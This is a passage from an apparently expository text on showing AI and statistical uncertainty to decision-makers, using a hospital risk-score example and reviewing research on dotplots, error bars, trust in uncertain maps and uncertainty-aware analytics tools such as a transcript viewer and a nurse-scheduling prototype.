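In its ordinary sense, the phrase covers possibilities that nobody has listed, which the notation does not cover. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) follows decision theorists in using "ambiguity" when probabilities are unknown but knowable, and reserving "uncertainty" for ill-defined situations in which even the possible outcomes are neither known nor knowable. The ward's two outcomes, deteriorating and not deteriorating, cover every case, so p makes sense. But a system that chooses among 20 diagnoses may be used for a patient whose disease is not on the list. Van der Bles and her co-authors call such unlisted possibilities a "none of the above" category and note that it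 is generally hard to put a probability on it.

### Direct and indirect uncertainty

Van der Bles and colleagues also distinguish direct from indirect uncertainty, which helps with the design of displays. Direct uncertainty is about the fact, number or hypothesis itself, while indirect uncertainty is about the quality of the evidence for it. In a criminal trial, an expert may testify that a DNA match is 10 million times more likely if the suspect is guilty than if he is innocent, which expresses direct uncertainty. Doubts about the size of the DNA database or contamination of the sample are indirect uncertainty, and they affect how much the court should trust that figure.

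On the ward, "5% risk" is a direct statement about patient B, and "no kidney patients in the training data" is an indirect one. A screen can omit either kind. Patient A's screen lacks a direct statement, while the most useful statement missing from patient B's is indirect. The Butler Review's complaint about the Iraq dossier largely concerned indirect uncertainty, since the intelligence committee's warnings were about the limits of the evidence behind its judgements.

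Experiments by Fygenson and colleagues suggest that people use indirect information. Participants played a grid operator deciding from a wind forecast whether to switch off a power line in an area of high fire danger. Adding a line of text about the forecasters' confidence changed the pattern of participants' decisions. The participants were members of the public, so nurses may respond differently.

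Indirect uncertainty differs from uncertainty unknown to the system, because somebody must recognise a weakness in the evidence before anyone can describe it. Van der Bles and her co-authors cite the sociologist Brian Wynne's term "ignorance" for gaps in knowledge that by definition go unrecognised. If nobody at the hospital had noticed that the kidney ward was missing from the data, the screen could not have shown an indirect statement about it.

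### Similar pairs in other research

Several published distinctions resemble the two gaps but do not match them. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) separates a system's ability to estimate uncertainty from its ability to report it, and notes that joint decisions need both, while a system acting alone needs only the estimate. This is the closest parallel, but a nurse can still misread a perfectly reported score. *Towards Better Analysis of Machine Learning Models* (2017) divides uncertainty by origin into a machine side, such as an imperfect model, and a human side, such as incorrect feedback from an expert. The uncertainty in patient B's and patient D's cases would both fall on the machine side, regardless of what the nurse sees. *The Role of Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Visual Analytics* compares the uncertainty in a system with the user's awareness of it,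 but does not address whether the system has estimated that uncertainty.

*From Defense to Advocacy* (2026), a paper on privacy, uses the Johari window, a grid from 1950s psychology that sorts facts by which of two parties knows them. On the ward, only the system has A's risk of 30%, only the nurse knows about the other patient's new confusion, and neither has B's actual risk of 40%. The grid has a natural place for the nurse's own knowledge but none for a wrong number from the system, such as B's 5%, so p, q and b are also needed to describe the ward.

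### A blind spot that the builder knows about

One might object that the distinction disappears once the developers learn of a gap in what the system knows. If they know that the training data contained no kidney patients, then B's uncertainty is apparently no longer unknown, and they have merely failed to tell the user about it.

The objection is right about the existence of the blind spot. The developers could tell the nurse about it, and if they do not, they are not conveying that uncertainty to the user. But the model still outputs 5%, and nobody yet knows that the right figure is 40%, or even that 5% is too low. The case therefore contains both gaps, and telling the nurse about the blind spot closes only part of one.

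A warning is of limited use to the nurse for the same reason. Suppose she reads "not tested on kidney patients" and considers just two possibilities, that B's risk is 5% or 40%. She should call if she thinks the chance of the higher figure is more than about 43%. She can't estimate that chance from the warning, so she has to rely on what she knows about kidney patients. The warning is still useful because it stops her from treating the 5% as settled. Some methods can raise such warnings automatically for unfamiliar cases.

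Scientific American's *The Problem with Failing to Admit We Don't Know* describes a modest precedent from official statistics, a graphic of British migration figures with the note "known uncertainty in survey estimate". The word "known" mattered because the survey had other limitations, and the figures later turned out to have systematically under-reported migration. A careful reader could have inferred from the note that the true error might be larger, but not by how much or in which direction.

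The developers need outcomes from the kidney ward to close the gap between p and q. Suppose they collect them and retrain the model, and B's score rises to 40%. The estimate is now right, but it is still below the 50% threshold for a flag. The plain screen still shows "not flagged", the nurse still believes the probability is 13%, and not calling still leads to a loss of 2 units. *From Defense to Advocacy* describes the same shift in privacy, where better inference moves facts from "known to neither" to "known only to the algorithm". Patient B gets a doctor only if the hospital also changes the screen.

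## Ways of drawing uncertainty and how people read them

A designer has to decide how much of an uncertain estimate to show (one number, a range or the whole distribution) and which visual property to represent it with, such as position, length, area, darkness or blur. People read some of these properties more accurately than others. Experiments in the 1980s established that people judge positions better than areas, and Mason, Cook and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Noisy Work of Uncertainty Visualisation* that some studies of uncertainty displays have only repeated this finding.

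The ward's risk score predicts a yes-or-no outcome, so "30%" is the whole forecast. A forecast of a quantity, such as a blood pressure or an arrival time, also has a spread, which most of the displays below are designed to show. Suppose a model forecasts that a bus will arrive in 12 minutes, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 3 minutes. A traveller wants to reach the stop as late as she can while accepting a 10% risk of missing the bus. The 10% point of a normal distribution is 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, so she should arrive by 12 − 1.28 × 3, or about 8.2 minutes from now. The displays differ in how easily she can find that time.

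### Numbers and frequency statements

A percentage takes the least effort to read, because the reader only has to compare it with a threshold. Words are worse because people interpret a phrase such as "very likely" differently, and its meaning can also shift with the context, as Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) note in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*.

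Percentages are hard to use when the reader has to combine several. Suppose the nurse reads that 19% of the ward's patients deteriorate, that the plain screen flags 37% of those who do, and that it also flags 3.7% of those who do not. Few people could work out from this how likely a flagged patient is to deteriorate. The same facts can be given as frequencies: the screen flags 10 of 100 patients, and 7 of those 10 deteriorate. *When (ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016) cites experiments by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage in which frequencies helped both lay people and medical experts reason correctly about such problems. An icon array draws the frequency as a grid of small figures, one for each patient, some of them coloured. Icon arrays help people judge health risks more accurately but take up a lot of space.

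One sentence about a quantity can give only one point of its distribution. For the example bus, "There is an 85% chance that the bus comes in 8.9 minutes or later" and "There is a 99% chance that it comes in 5 minutes or later" are both true. Fernandes and colleagues suspect that people read 85% and 99% as nearly the same high chance, although the two times here are almost four minutes apart. A traveller who wants a 90% chance has to guess a time between them.

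### Traffic-light categories

A traffic light display shows only which band a probability falls in. The ward could use green below 20%, amber from 20% to 50%, and red above 50%. The nurse then only has to remember what to do for each colour. At the usual costs, she calls for amber and red, which corrects the plain screen's mistake about the 30% group.

But the cut-offs, like the fixed flag, assume one set of costs. When a call costs 2 units, amber covers both a patient at 25%, for whom the nurse should not call, and a patient at 45%, for whom she should. The colours also exaggerate the difference between patients at 19% and 21% and hide the much larger one between patients at 21% and 49%. A nurse could also take amber to mean either that the risk is moderate or that the system's prediction is uncertain.

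The status labels in OneBusAway, a phone app for live bus times, have a similar weakness. Kay and colleagues surveyed 172 users, who often described their worst experience as a wrong status, such as "departed" for a bus that had not yet come. The researchers conclude that reducing any noisy estimate to a category will produce such errors, and that showing the status as a probability could lessen the problem.

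People can also start to ignore a category over time. Kay and colleagues describe experiments by Joslyn and LeClerc in which people decided whether to salt roads before a possible frost. Those who saw probabilities made better decisions than those who were told the best choice. The suggested explanation is that following the best advice sometimes means salting roads that never freeze, and after a few false alarms people stop following it. On the ward, about 21 of the 30 calls for the 30% group would look like false alarms.

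### Error bars and intervals

An error bar is a line through an estimate, and its length may stand for one standard deviation, one standard error or a 95% interval, so the reader has to know which. A 95% interval can be either a prediction interval, which should contain the next bus's arrival time in 95% of cases, or a confidence interval, which describes how precisely the data determine the average. If the bus forecast rests on 100 earlier trips, the prediction interval runs from about 6 to 18 minutes, but the confidence interval for the average runs only from 11.4 to 12.6. A traveller who mistakes the confidence interval for a prediction interval and arrives at 11.4 minutes will miss the bus about 42% of the time.

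Readers who know what the interval represents still have to imagine the distribution inside it. If our traveller treats all times between 6.1 and 17.9 minutes as equally likely, she will go to the stop at about 7.3 minutes, almost a minute earlier than necessary. People comparing two estimates often wrongly assume that overlapping confidence intervals always mean there is no significant difference.

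Some readers do not see the interval as uncertainty. Fernandes and colleagues, citing work by Savelli and Joslyn from 2013, call this a deterministic construal error. For example, a reader given a forecast range for the day's highest temperature may take the lower end to be the day's lowest temperature. Reading the hurricane cone as the size of the storm is a similar mistake. In both cases the interpretation seems sensible, and nothing in the picture contradicts it.

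Kay and colleagues object more generally to error bars because the bar is a separate mark from the estimate, which lets a reader treat it as secondary and discount it. They therefore prefer displays in which the estimate and its uncertainty are parts of the same shape.

### Density, gradient and cumulative plots

A density plot shows the distribution as a hill, and the area under any part of the hill is the probability of that range. Readers can easily see which times are most likely. But to find the 10% point, they have to judge where a vertical line would cut off a tenth of the area, and people are not good at judging areas.

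Hills also fit badly into small rows. The area under each hill must total 100%, so the hill for a forecast with a standard deviation of 1 minute is three times as tall as the hill for one with a standard deviation of 3 minutes. If a designer gives every hill the same height, precise and vague forecasts become hard to compare. Kay and colleagues compromised by shrinking only the hills that were too tall for the row, which were those of the most certain forecasts.

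A gradient plot shows likelihood by darkness instead of height, fading towards the less likely values. Darkness is harder to convert into a number than height is, although several studies found little difference in performance between the two kinds of plot. A rough impression may be enough for some purposes. In an experiment by Jung and colleagues, drivers of an electric car worried less about running out of charge when they saw the remaining range as a gradient instead of a single number.

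A cumulative plot shows a running total. In the version that suits a bus traveller, the curve starts at 100% and falls, and its height at any time is the chance that the bus has yet to come. To find when that chance is 90%, she moves across from 90% on the vertical axis to the curve and reads 8.2 minutes below it. She doesn't have to judge an area. The drawback is that cumulative plots are unfamiliar. In a 1987 experiment by Ibrekk and Morgan, people needed training to use them and had particular trouble finding the average.

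### Building a quantile dotplot

A quantile dotplot turns the hill into a small number of dots that the reader can count. With 20 dots, each stands for 5% of the probability. The designer divides the distribution into 20 equal slices and puts one dot at the middle of each, which means at the times by which the chance of arrival has reached 2.5%, 7.5%, 12.5% and so on up to 97.5%. For the example bus, the first four dots are at 6.1, 7.7, 8.5 and 9.2 minutes, and the last is at 17.9. Dots that are close together then go into a column, here one for every two minutes:

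```
                 o
                 o
            o    o    o
            o    o    o
       o    o    o    o    o
  o    o    o    o    o    o    o
  6    8   10   12   14   16   18   minutes from now
```

The traveller accepts a 10% risk, so she counts two dots from the left and arrives before the third. The exact answer, 8.2 minutes, lies between the second dot at 7.7 and the third at 8.5. Stacking has put both dots in the column at 8, so she reads "about 8 minutes". If she were going to a job interview and accepted only a 5% risk, she would count one dot and arrive by about 7 minutes.

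Kay and colleagues, who introduced this plot, use evenly spaced slices because random draws would give a different picture of the same forecast each time. The plot can leave out unlikely early or late arrivals. It has no dots before 6 minutes, so a reader could conclude that the bus cannot come earlier, though the chance that it does is over 2%. More dots would show smaller risks but take longer to count.

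### What the transit experiments found

Kay and colleagues tested how precisely people read probabilities from four displays: a density plot, a dotplot with 20 dots, a dotplot with 100 dots, and a stripe plot, which marks 50 possible arrival times as thin lines. Nine in ten of the 541 participants used OneBusAway. Each participant saw every display once, in one of four scenarios. For example, they might be thinking of buying a coffee before catching a bus and have to estimate the chance that it would come within ten minutes. They answered on a slider from 0 to 100.

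On average, people slightly overestimated the chances with every display, but their answers varied more with some displays than with others. For a true probability of 50%, the standard deviation of the answers was about 11 percentage points with 20 dots, 13 with either the density plot or 100 dots, and 16 with stripes. Answers probably varied least with 20 dots because people recognise groups of up to about four objects without counting them, and few columns of a 20-dot plot are taller than that. With 100 dots, people stop counting and judge the area instead, as they do with a density plot.

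Participants were also more confident with 20 dots (81 out of 100, against 73 with 100 dots). This was the only display on which greater confidence went with smaller errors, though the correlation was weak (−0.18). Participants rated its visual appeal at 43 out of 100, compared with 66 for the density plot. The 20-dot display was slightly more precise than the density plot, and the researchers recommend either for small screens.

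Fernandes and colleagues paid people for their decisions, because someone who reads a probability well can still decide badly. They assigned 408 online workers to one of ten displays of when a bus would arrive, including one that gave an arrival time without uncertainty. In one scenario, participants earned 8 coins for each minute of television at home and 14 for each minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 for each minute at the bus stop. They made 40 such decisions and saw after each one when the bus had come. To exclude luck, the researchers scored each decision by its average payoff over all possible arrival times, as a share of the best achievable.

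After 40 rounds, people with the 50-dot plot reached about 97% of the best payoff, compared with about 92% for people with no uncertainty information (a difference of 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 2 to 8). The dots therefore removed roughly 60% of the avoidable loss. Decisions also became more consistent. Cumulative plots did almost as well, despite their reputation for confusing the public, which suggests that this much practice can replace formal training. Density and interval plots did less well.

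The results for text depended on which probability the sentence contained. People shown the 99% or 60% statement made decisions nearly as good as those shown 20 dots, while people shown the 85% statement hardly improved. The researchers think a single sentence cannot fit travellers whose costs vary, so its success in one set of scenarios may be an accident. They therefore do not conclude that 99% is the right level to show.

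Both studies found that a few countable dots work better than a density plot, but three researchers worked on both, so the second is not an independent replication. Both also used bus times, and participants in the second learned from immediate feedback, which a nurse seldom gets. Neither study tested AI advice on a question where the person already had an opinion.

Dots could also show a nurse the disagreement within an ensemble, such as the one model in ten that gave patient B a much higher risk than the others did. Each dot would then stand for a possible probability rather than a possible outcome. Readers may confuse the two, and the transit experiments did not test this use.

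### Animated draws

A hypothetical outcome plot is a short animation in which each frame shows one random draw from the forecast. For a bus forecast, the first frame might show the bus arriving after 10 minutes, the next after 14, and the next after 11. Viewers can judge how likely an outcome is by how often it appears, so they don't need to know statistics.

The method is most attractive for comparisons. Suppose a second bus is due in 14 minutes with a standard deviation of 4, independently of the first. The viewer can count the frames in which the first bus arrives earlier, which will be about 66% over a long run. Few people could get that figure from error bars, which would show two overlapping intervals.

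Viewers have to watch many frames to judge a probability accurately. About one traveller in eight (0.9²⁰, or 12%) would watch 20 frames without seeing any of the early arrivals she is worried about, those before 8.2 minutes. For an event with a 30% chance, an estimate from counting 20 frames has a standard error of 10 percentage points, and 100 frames reduce this only to about 5. A static dotplot with evenly spaced quantiles has no such sampling error.

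Hullman, Resnick and Adar reported in 2015 that animated draws led to more accurate probability estimates than error bars and violin plots (mirrored density plots) for some tasks. Kale and colleagues reported in 2018 that animated draws helped untrained observers judge trends in ambiguous data. Mason and colleagues are cautious about both studies. In the first, many participants said that group A was more likely to be larger when group B had the higher average, so some may have misunderstood the question. In the second, the comparison of error bars with animated bars changed the statistic, the shape and the movement at once, so any of the three could explain the result. A follow-up experiment in the second study compared animated samples with overlaid ones, which is a fairer test of the movement.

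### Colours that fade as uncertainty grows

Position on a map already shows location, so designers often use colour to show both the estimate and its uncertainty. A two-variable colour scale might use hue for temperature and paler colours for less certain values. The reader has to match each colour to a square legend with two axes. Mason and colleagues mapped simulated temperatures for the counties of Iowa this way, and the pattern looked stronger in the version with more error, although the paler colours should have made it look weaker.

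The value-suppressing palette, which Correll, Moritz and Heer published in 2018, merges colours as uncertainty grows. For example, the most certain values might have eight distinct colours, less certain ones four, then two, and the least certain a single grey. The reader then cannot extract a precise value where none is justified. According to Mason and colleagues, though, people tend to read maps that use this palette in the same way as ordinary one-variable maps.

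The designer also has to decide how much uncertainty counts as high. Mason and colleagues print two maps of the same low-error data in the same palette. The first shows a clear wave of temperatures, but the wave is not visible in the second. The only difference is that the second map stretches its uncertainty scale to fit the range of errors in the data, so small errors get the colours meant for large ones. A designer who lets the software set the scale may therefore hide a pattern that the data support.

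### Should a display hide unreliable patterns?

Mason and colleagues nevertheless think a good uncertainty display should hide patterns that noise overwhelms and make well-supported ones easy to see, in proportion to the confidence each deserves. They call this signal suppression. An estimate with an error bar doesn't achieve it, because the reader can look at the estimate and ignore the bar.

Some researchers favour showing samples from the distribution in the form of the original chart. A pixel map, for example, splits each county into many small cells and colours each cell using a separate draw from that county's distribution. The cells in a county have similar colours when the error is small, so the pattern across the map is visible, but as the error grows, neighbouring cells differ more and the pattern disappears. The map therefore needs no separate scale for uncertainty.

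This argument is persuasive when people are searching for patterns. Suppose a hospital manager compares deterioration rates across wards, and the true rate is 19% everywhere. By chance alone, the observed rate has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points on a ward with 10 patients and 2 points on a ward with 400. The small wards will tend to fill the top and bottom of the ranking, and a manager using an ordinary coloured map would investigate them for no reason.

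Other researchers treat uncertainty as information that the reader needs in its own right. Spiegelhalter recommends coloured icons that show a risk directly. The nurse needs this kind of information too. If the ensemble's forecasts for a patient run from 5% to 60% and average 30%, a screen that faded this patient would draw attention away from someone for whom a call is the better choice and a second opinion is unusually valuable. Whether a doubtful signal deserves attention here depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and suppressing signals in proportion to their statistical uncertainty ignores that harm.

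Mason and colleagues see nothing wrong with displaying a probability or a variance, but they object to calling the result an uncertainty visualisation, because the uncertainty is then the message and any ordinary chart can show it. The two sides therefore disagree more about what to call the nurse's screen than about the screen itself. Mason and colleagues also say that a display can treat uncertainty as noise only when somebody has quantified its effect, so a pixel map would not help kidney patients like B.

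Their criticism of the experiments is harder to dismiss. Most studies ask participants to read off a value, such as a probability. An encoding meant to suppress uncertain values by making them hard to extract will score badly on such a test even when it works as intended. The 2016 bus experiment used this kind of test, which is reasonable for travellers who need the probability but provides no evidence about suppression. Poorly worded questions are another problem. When Gschwandtner and colleagues asked for the probability that an interval had already ended, participants gave the probability that it had started, so some published misreadings of charts may have come from misunderstood questions.

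Mason and colleagues point to the lineup as a model for better tests of uncertainty displays. In a lineup, a viewer sees one plot of real data among plots generated by chance alone and picks the one that looks most different. With 20 plots, a guess is right 5% of the time, so the result works like a significance test. They think the lineup would have to be adapted, because it serves the same purpose as the displays it would evaluate.

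### Uncertainty and trust in maps

Designers also worry that people who read an uncertainty display correctly will trust its source less. Earlier evidence was mixed. Joslyn and colleagues found that weather maps with predictive intervals kept people's trust. In Padilla and colleagues' study of COVID-19 forecasts, trust rose as the display included more forecasts, then levelled off and even declined.

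Srivastava, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps*, measured trust directly. They showed 161 Americans six maps each, on subjects such as housing and crime, with a circle for each state. For 79 participants, the circles were blurred to show low, moderate or high uncertainty, while the other 82 saw sharp circles. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well 12 adjectives, including "accurate", "honest" and "reliable", described each map, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a trust score.

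Trust was lower for the maps with blur. The paper describes participants who saw them as 62.8% less likely to give a higher rating, but this is a fall in the odds, not in the probability. The last column below converts the odds ratios, for a case in which half of the ratings in the comparison condition reach a given level:

| Maps | Compared with | Odds ratio | Share reaching the same level, if 50% do in the comparison |
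|---|---|---|---|
| All maps with blur | No blur | 0.37 | 27% |
| Mostly low uncertainty | No blur | 0.61 (not significant) | 38% |
| Mostly moderate uncertainty | Mostly low | 0.47 | 32% |
| Mostly high uncertainty | Mostly low | 0.32 | 24% |

Srivastava and colleagues call low uncertainty "trust-neutral", which goes a little beyond their result, since the estimated effect was negative and the study may have been too small to confirm it. People doubted the map's numbers more than the mapmaker's honesty. The effect was strongest for adjectives about accuracy, such as "error-free" and "correct", while ratings of "fair" and "honest" did not differ significantly.

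This fall in trust may not be harmful. If most of a map's values are imprecise, a reader who rates it as less accurate has understood it. The study could not check whether the fall was justified, because the uncertainty levels were artificial. The researchers assigned them to states so that region and population would not distort the comparison. The study also tested only blur, and it measured trust rather than reliance because participants made no decisions.

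### Why chart authors leave uncertainty out

Most published charts omit uncertainty. *Maybe, Maybe Not* (Mehta, 2023) cites a count of 449 charts that readers would use to draw inferences, taken from journalism, social surveys and economic estimates. Only 14 of them showed uncertainty accurately. Mehta also counted the charts in a *New York Times* series for students and found that 6 of 136 showed uncertainty.

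For *Why Authors Don't Visualize Uncertainty* (2019), Jessica Hullman surveyed and interviewed 103 people who regularly make charts for others. Only a quarter of those surveyed included uncertainty in at least half of their charts. Participants found uncertainty hard to calculate, draw and explain. They also expected it to overwhelm readers or obscure the chart's message, and some feared it would reduce trust in their conclusions. The sample probably overrepresented people who are enthusiastic about showing uncertainty, so the usual rate may be even lower.

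Many of the same authors said that showing uncertainty was important, so Hullman did not think the practical difficulties were enough to explain why they left it out. She attributed the omission to shared expectations about what a chart is for. Authors who see a chart as a way to deliver a clear signal can think it reasonable to leave uncertainty out, even if they value showing it in principle. Better software would help authors who cannot calculate an interval, but it would not persuade those who think an interval spoils the chart.

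Some readers also prefer not to see uncertainty. Five participants in the bus survey feared that they would be responsible for a wrong decision if the app showed them the chances, and one said that someone who misses the bus now "can just blame the app". Similarly, a nurse who sees "30%" and does not call could be blamed for that decision, whereas with the plain screen she could say that the system had not flagged the patient.

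## Visual analytics tools that carry uncertainty through an analysis

A chart shows the result of one analysis, with its assumptions already fixed. An interactive tool lets the reader see where a number came from, change part of the analysis and run it again. Suppose a patient on the ward has a risk score of 10%, but his blood test has not come back, so the software has assumed a normal result, the most common one. With a raised result, the score would be 60%. The nurse cannot learn this from a chart of the 10% score. In an interactive tool, she could click on the score, see that the test result is an assumption, switch it to "raised" and watch the score change.

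MacEachren argued in 2015 that visualisation researchers had concentrated on drawing uncertain data and almost entirely ignored how people reason with it. He thought that when nobody can list the possible outcomes, a tool should help people gather more information and try out scenarios.

### How uncertainty reaches the user

In *The Role of Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Visual Analytics* (2016), Sacha, Senaratne and colleagues follow uncertainty through a tool step by step. It starts in the data, for example when someone mistypes a pulse or a sensor drops out. The software adds more when it cleans the records and fills gaps, as it did with the blood test. Developers may then choose a model's variables and parameters badly, and users may apply the model to a task it doesn't suit. The chart type may not fit the data, and overlapping marks or low resolution on the screen can hide patterns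 or create false ones.

In interactive tools, the link between the picture and the model is a further source of uncertainty. Some tools let an analyst adjust the model by moving or highlighting items on the screen. If the software responds to that action by making the wrong change to the model, the next picture reflects something the analyst did not intend.

The human side of the model has three loops. In the exploration loop, the user tries different actions and observes the response until she trusts her findings. In the verification loop, she uses her own knowledge to interpret these findings as evidence for or against a hypothesis. In the knowledge loop, she accepts a conclusion once she trusts the evidence enough. For example, a nurse might see pulse rates rising in six neighbouring patients, suspect an infection, find two high temperatures and report an outbreak. If a faulty monitor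 caused the apparent rise, the error can pass through all three loops, especially because people accept confirming evidence more readily than contrary evidence.

The user's awareness of uncertainty connects the two sides. Sacha and colleagues rate the chance of error highest when the results are uncertain and the user doesn't know it or believes they are certain. They rate trust highest when the user believes there is no uncertainty, whether or not that is true. A user who suspects uncertainty where there is none trusts good results too little. Sacha and colleagues based these ratings on reasoning, not measurement. They also suggest that awareness can increase trust, but later list this as an open question. In the map experiment by Srivastava and colleagues, showing uncertainty reduced trust.

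### Eight guidelines for designers

The paper derives eight guidelines from the model. The ward examples are new:

| Guideline | Possible use on the ward |
|---|---|
| Quantify uncertainty in each component | Record which measurements are missing or old |
| Propagate and combine uncertainties | Calculate how a missing test affects the score |
| Visualise uncertainty | Show the scores that the test could lead to |
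| Let users explore uncertainty interactively | Let the nurse try a possible test result |
| Make the tool's functions accessible | Offer a simpler mode to new staff |
| Support reasoning that takes uncertainty into account | Attach the score's uncertainty to the nurse's notes |
| Analyse users' behaviour for signs of problems and bias | Notice that she never opens the records of low-scoring patients |
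| Let users track and review their analysis | Let the team go through the night's decisions in the morning |

Later experiments bear most directly on visualising uncertainty, and their results differ. Bus travellers made better decisions with dotplots, but hospital staff in the scheduling study described below misread shaded bands. Another experiment described below, on guided exploration, tested a system that learns from users' behaviour. Such studies test one feature at a time, so they cannot show whether the eight guidelines work together. The first guideline is also hard to follow in full, because Sacha and colleagues knew of no method for quantifying the uncertainty that arises between model and picture.

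### Passing uncertainty from one step to the next

Suppose 70% of patients like the one with the missing blood test have a normal result and 30% have a raised one. His risk is then 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 60%, or 25%. This is above the nurse's 20% threshold, so she should call the doctor. The software's estimate of 10% led to the opposite decision because the software treated an assumed normal result as a measured one.

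A tool that passes on only the average, 25%, also leaves out how much the nurse would gain from getting the laboratory result sooner. If the result came back at once, she would call only if it was raised. Her average loss would then be 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.65 units, instead of the 1 unit for calling now, so hurrying the test could reduce her average loss by up to 0.35 units.

When many inputs are uncertain, software can use Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a possible value for each input, runs the model, repeats this perhaps a thousand times and passes all the results to the next step. The draws have to reflect how the inputs depend on each other. For example, two steps might add errors with standard deviations of 3 and 4 to a blood-pressure forecast. If the errors are independent, the total standard deviation is √(3² + 4²), or 5. If they always rise and fall together in proportion,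 it is 7, and the variance is 49 instead of 25. Sacha and colleagues warn that combined uncertainties can exceed the sum of their parts, and acknowledge that their model does not calculate the combined uncertainty.

One option is to merge all the sources into a single score, with weights set by the user. This saves space but hides the cause of the uncertainty. The nurse needs to know the cause because a missing test is a reason to ring the laboratory, while a lack of similar patients in the training data is a reason to ask a colleague.

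### Linked views, details and review lists

Linked views show the same items in several displays, so that selecting a patient in a list also highlights her in a chart of measurements. MacEachren writes that putting data and uncertainty in separate views makes each easier to read, but users are more likely to ignore the uncertainty when the task is complex. Linking the views might help, though he found surprisingly few tests of such systems.

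Detail on demand keeps the main screen simple by showing more information only when the user hovers or clicks, but it needs a visible cue. If the patient with the assumed blood test has no mark beside his score, he looks like any other patient at 10%, and the nurse has no reason to click.

A tool can also rank cases for review, and it should rank them by how much a further check could save, which can give a different order from ranking by uncertainty. The patient who is waiting for his blood test has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Another patient has complete data and a risk of 50% on which all the ensemble's members agree, so her entropy is 1 bit and a list sorted by entropy puts her first. But the nurse should call about her anyway, and nothing in the ensemble's predictions suggests that a further check would change this. Ranking by how much a check could save puts the patient with the missing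 blood test first.

### Following a word through Confides

*Confides* (Ha, Lim and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for intelligence analysts who work with automatic transcripts of speech. The team interviewed a language specialist from the US Department of Defense, then held feedback meetings every two weeks for a year. In their example, an analyst uses President Nixon's secret White House tapes to learn about two pandas that China gave to the United States. The sound on the tapes is poor because the microphones were hidden.

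The analyst uploads a recording, and Amazon's transcription service returns the words, each with a confidence score from 0 to 1. Confides underlines each word with an opacity that represents its score, and shows the number when she hovers over the word. A row of rectangles above the transcript represents its segments, which end at pauses or changes of speaker. Longer segments have wider rectangles, and segments with lower average scores have fainter ones. Clicking on a rectangle plays that part of the recording.

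A search for "pandas" finds the word only twice in an hour and a half of audio. The first match has a score of 52%, in a segment that averages 80% and also contains "pan" and "panther". The analyst plays the audio, hears "pandas" in those places too, and corrects the text. The developers deliberately left out search-and-replace so that analysts would listen before changing anything. The analyst then searches for "pan", and a diagram of neighbouring words shows "zoo", which suggests that other mentions of "pandas" were also transcribed as "pan". The scores could not have helped her find these through the first search, because a search for "pandas" does not match "pan".

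Amazon does not disclose how it calculates the score, so words with a score of 52% may not be right about half the time. Averaging the scores across a segment can also hide a doubtful word. A segment with 19 words at 98% and one at 30% averages almost 95%, and the doubtful word may be the name the analyst needs. The faint rectangles also make the segments that most need checking the hardest to see, which suits someone looking for reliable passages better than someone looking for errors.

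The scores also apply only to the words, not to the conclusions an analyst draws from them. "April 1st" appears twice with a score of 100%, and the analyst in the example concludes, without listening, that the pandas arrived on that date. Even a perfect transcript would show only that somebody said "April 1st", not that the speaker was right or was talking about the arrival. When the analyst then looks for where the pandas would live, the transcript lists four cities known for their zoos, with scores from 93% to 100%. Nothing in these scores suggests an error, but the faulty grammar makes her suspicious, so she listens and learns that the pandas will go to a fifth city, Washington.

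Ha, Lim and colleagues demonstrate the tool with this example and leave user studies to future work. They note that earlier research was inconclusive about whether highlighting likely errors helps people correct transcripts.

### A scheduling tool that lowered confidence

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), by Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, tests a prototype on its intended users. The tool forecasts how many nurses a hospital ward will need over the next 30 days and how many will be unexpectedly absent. The researchers developed it over several rounds of design, for example grouping the model's hourly forecasts into early, late and night shifts after a co-design session with an experienced shift planner. They constructed the 95% prediction intervals by hand to suit the study's questions, so the study tests how people read intervals and does not evaluate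 the quality of the model's own.

The first version of the display showed only the forecast. The second added a shaded band for the interval and a button that explained how to read it. The third also let users compare last month's forecasts with what had happened. Sixteen people from one hospital used all three versions. Twelve were ward managers or their assistants, and four were registered nurses. The order of the first two versions varied, but the third always came last.

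Participants had to name particular days, such as days when the schedule needed to change. The table shows their average F1 scores and their confidence on a seven-point scale. An F1 score of 1 means that someone named all the right days and no wrong ones.

| Version | Days needing action | Least uncertain demand forecast | Most uncertain absence forecast | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 0.96 | Not asked | Not asked | 5.00 |
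| With band | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 3.94 |
| With band and past forecasts | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 4.44 |

Participants could find the days that needed action, but they did badly on questions about uncertainty. Many looked for the highest or lowest point of the band instead of its width. For example, if the band runs from 4 to 7 nurses on Monday and from 8 to 9 on Tuesday, Monday's forecast is less certain, but someone looking for the highest point would choose Tuesday. The explanation behind the button did not correct this mistake.

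Confidence differed significantly across the three versions (F(2, 21.36) = 5.68, p = .011). In pairwise comparisons, only the 1.10-point drop from the first version to the second was significant (p = .006). The partial recovery with the third version may be due to practice, since participants always used that version last.

People should be less confident when a forecast is uncertain, so a fall in confidence is not necessarily bad. But the low scores on the uncertainty questions suggest that confusion caused at least part of this one. Confidence was not significantly related to task performance (b = −1.41, p = .232), and Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that it was not a reliable sign of decision quality. That is plausible, but a study of 16 people is weak evidence for it. The 95% interval for the difference in confidence between someone who gets everything right and someone who gets everything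 wrong runs from about −3.8 to 0.9 points. The study also measured performance by whether people read the forecast correctly, not whether they made a good schedule.

One participant asked what to do with the uncertainty. Another suggested scheduling spare staff on days when absences are hard to predict, and a tool could calculate how many. Suppose a shift is expected to need 8 nurses, and being one nurse short costs four times as much as having one too many. The best plan provides enough nurses 80% of the time, which means scheduling 0.84 standard deviations above the forecast. That is about 9 nurses if the standard deviation is 1, and about 10 if it is 2. The researchers also recommend showing suggested actions next to the uncertainty, but their experiment did not test this.

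### Entering the user's own uncertainty

The nurse also has uncertain knowledge, which a tool can use only if she can enter it. *Towards Visualization-Supported Uncertainty Elicitation*, by Piccolotto, Öztank and colleagues, draws on research since the 1970s into elicitation, the process of obtaining such judgements from experts.

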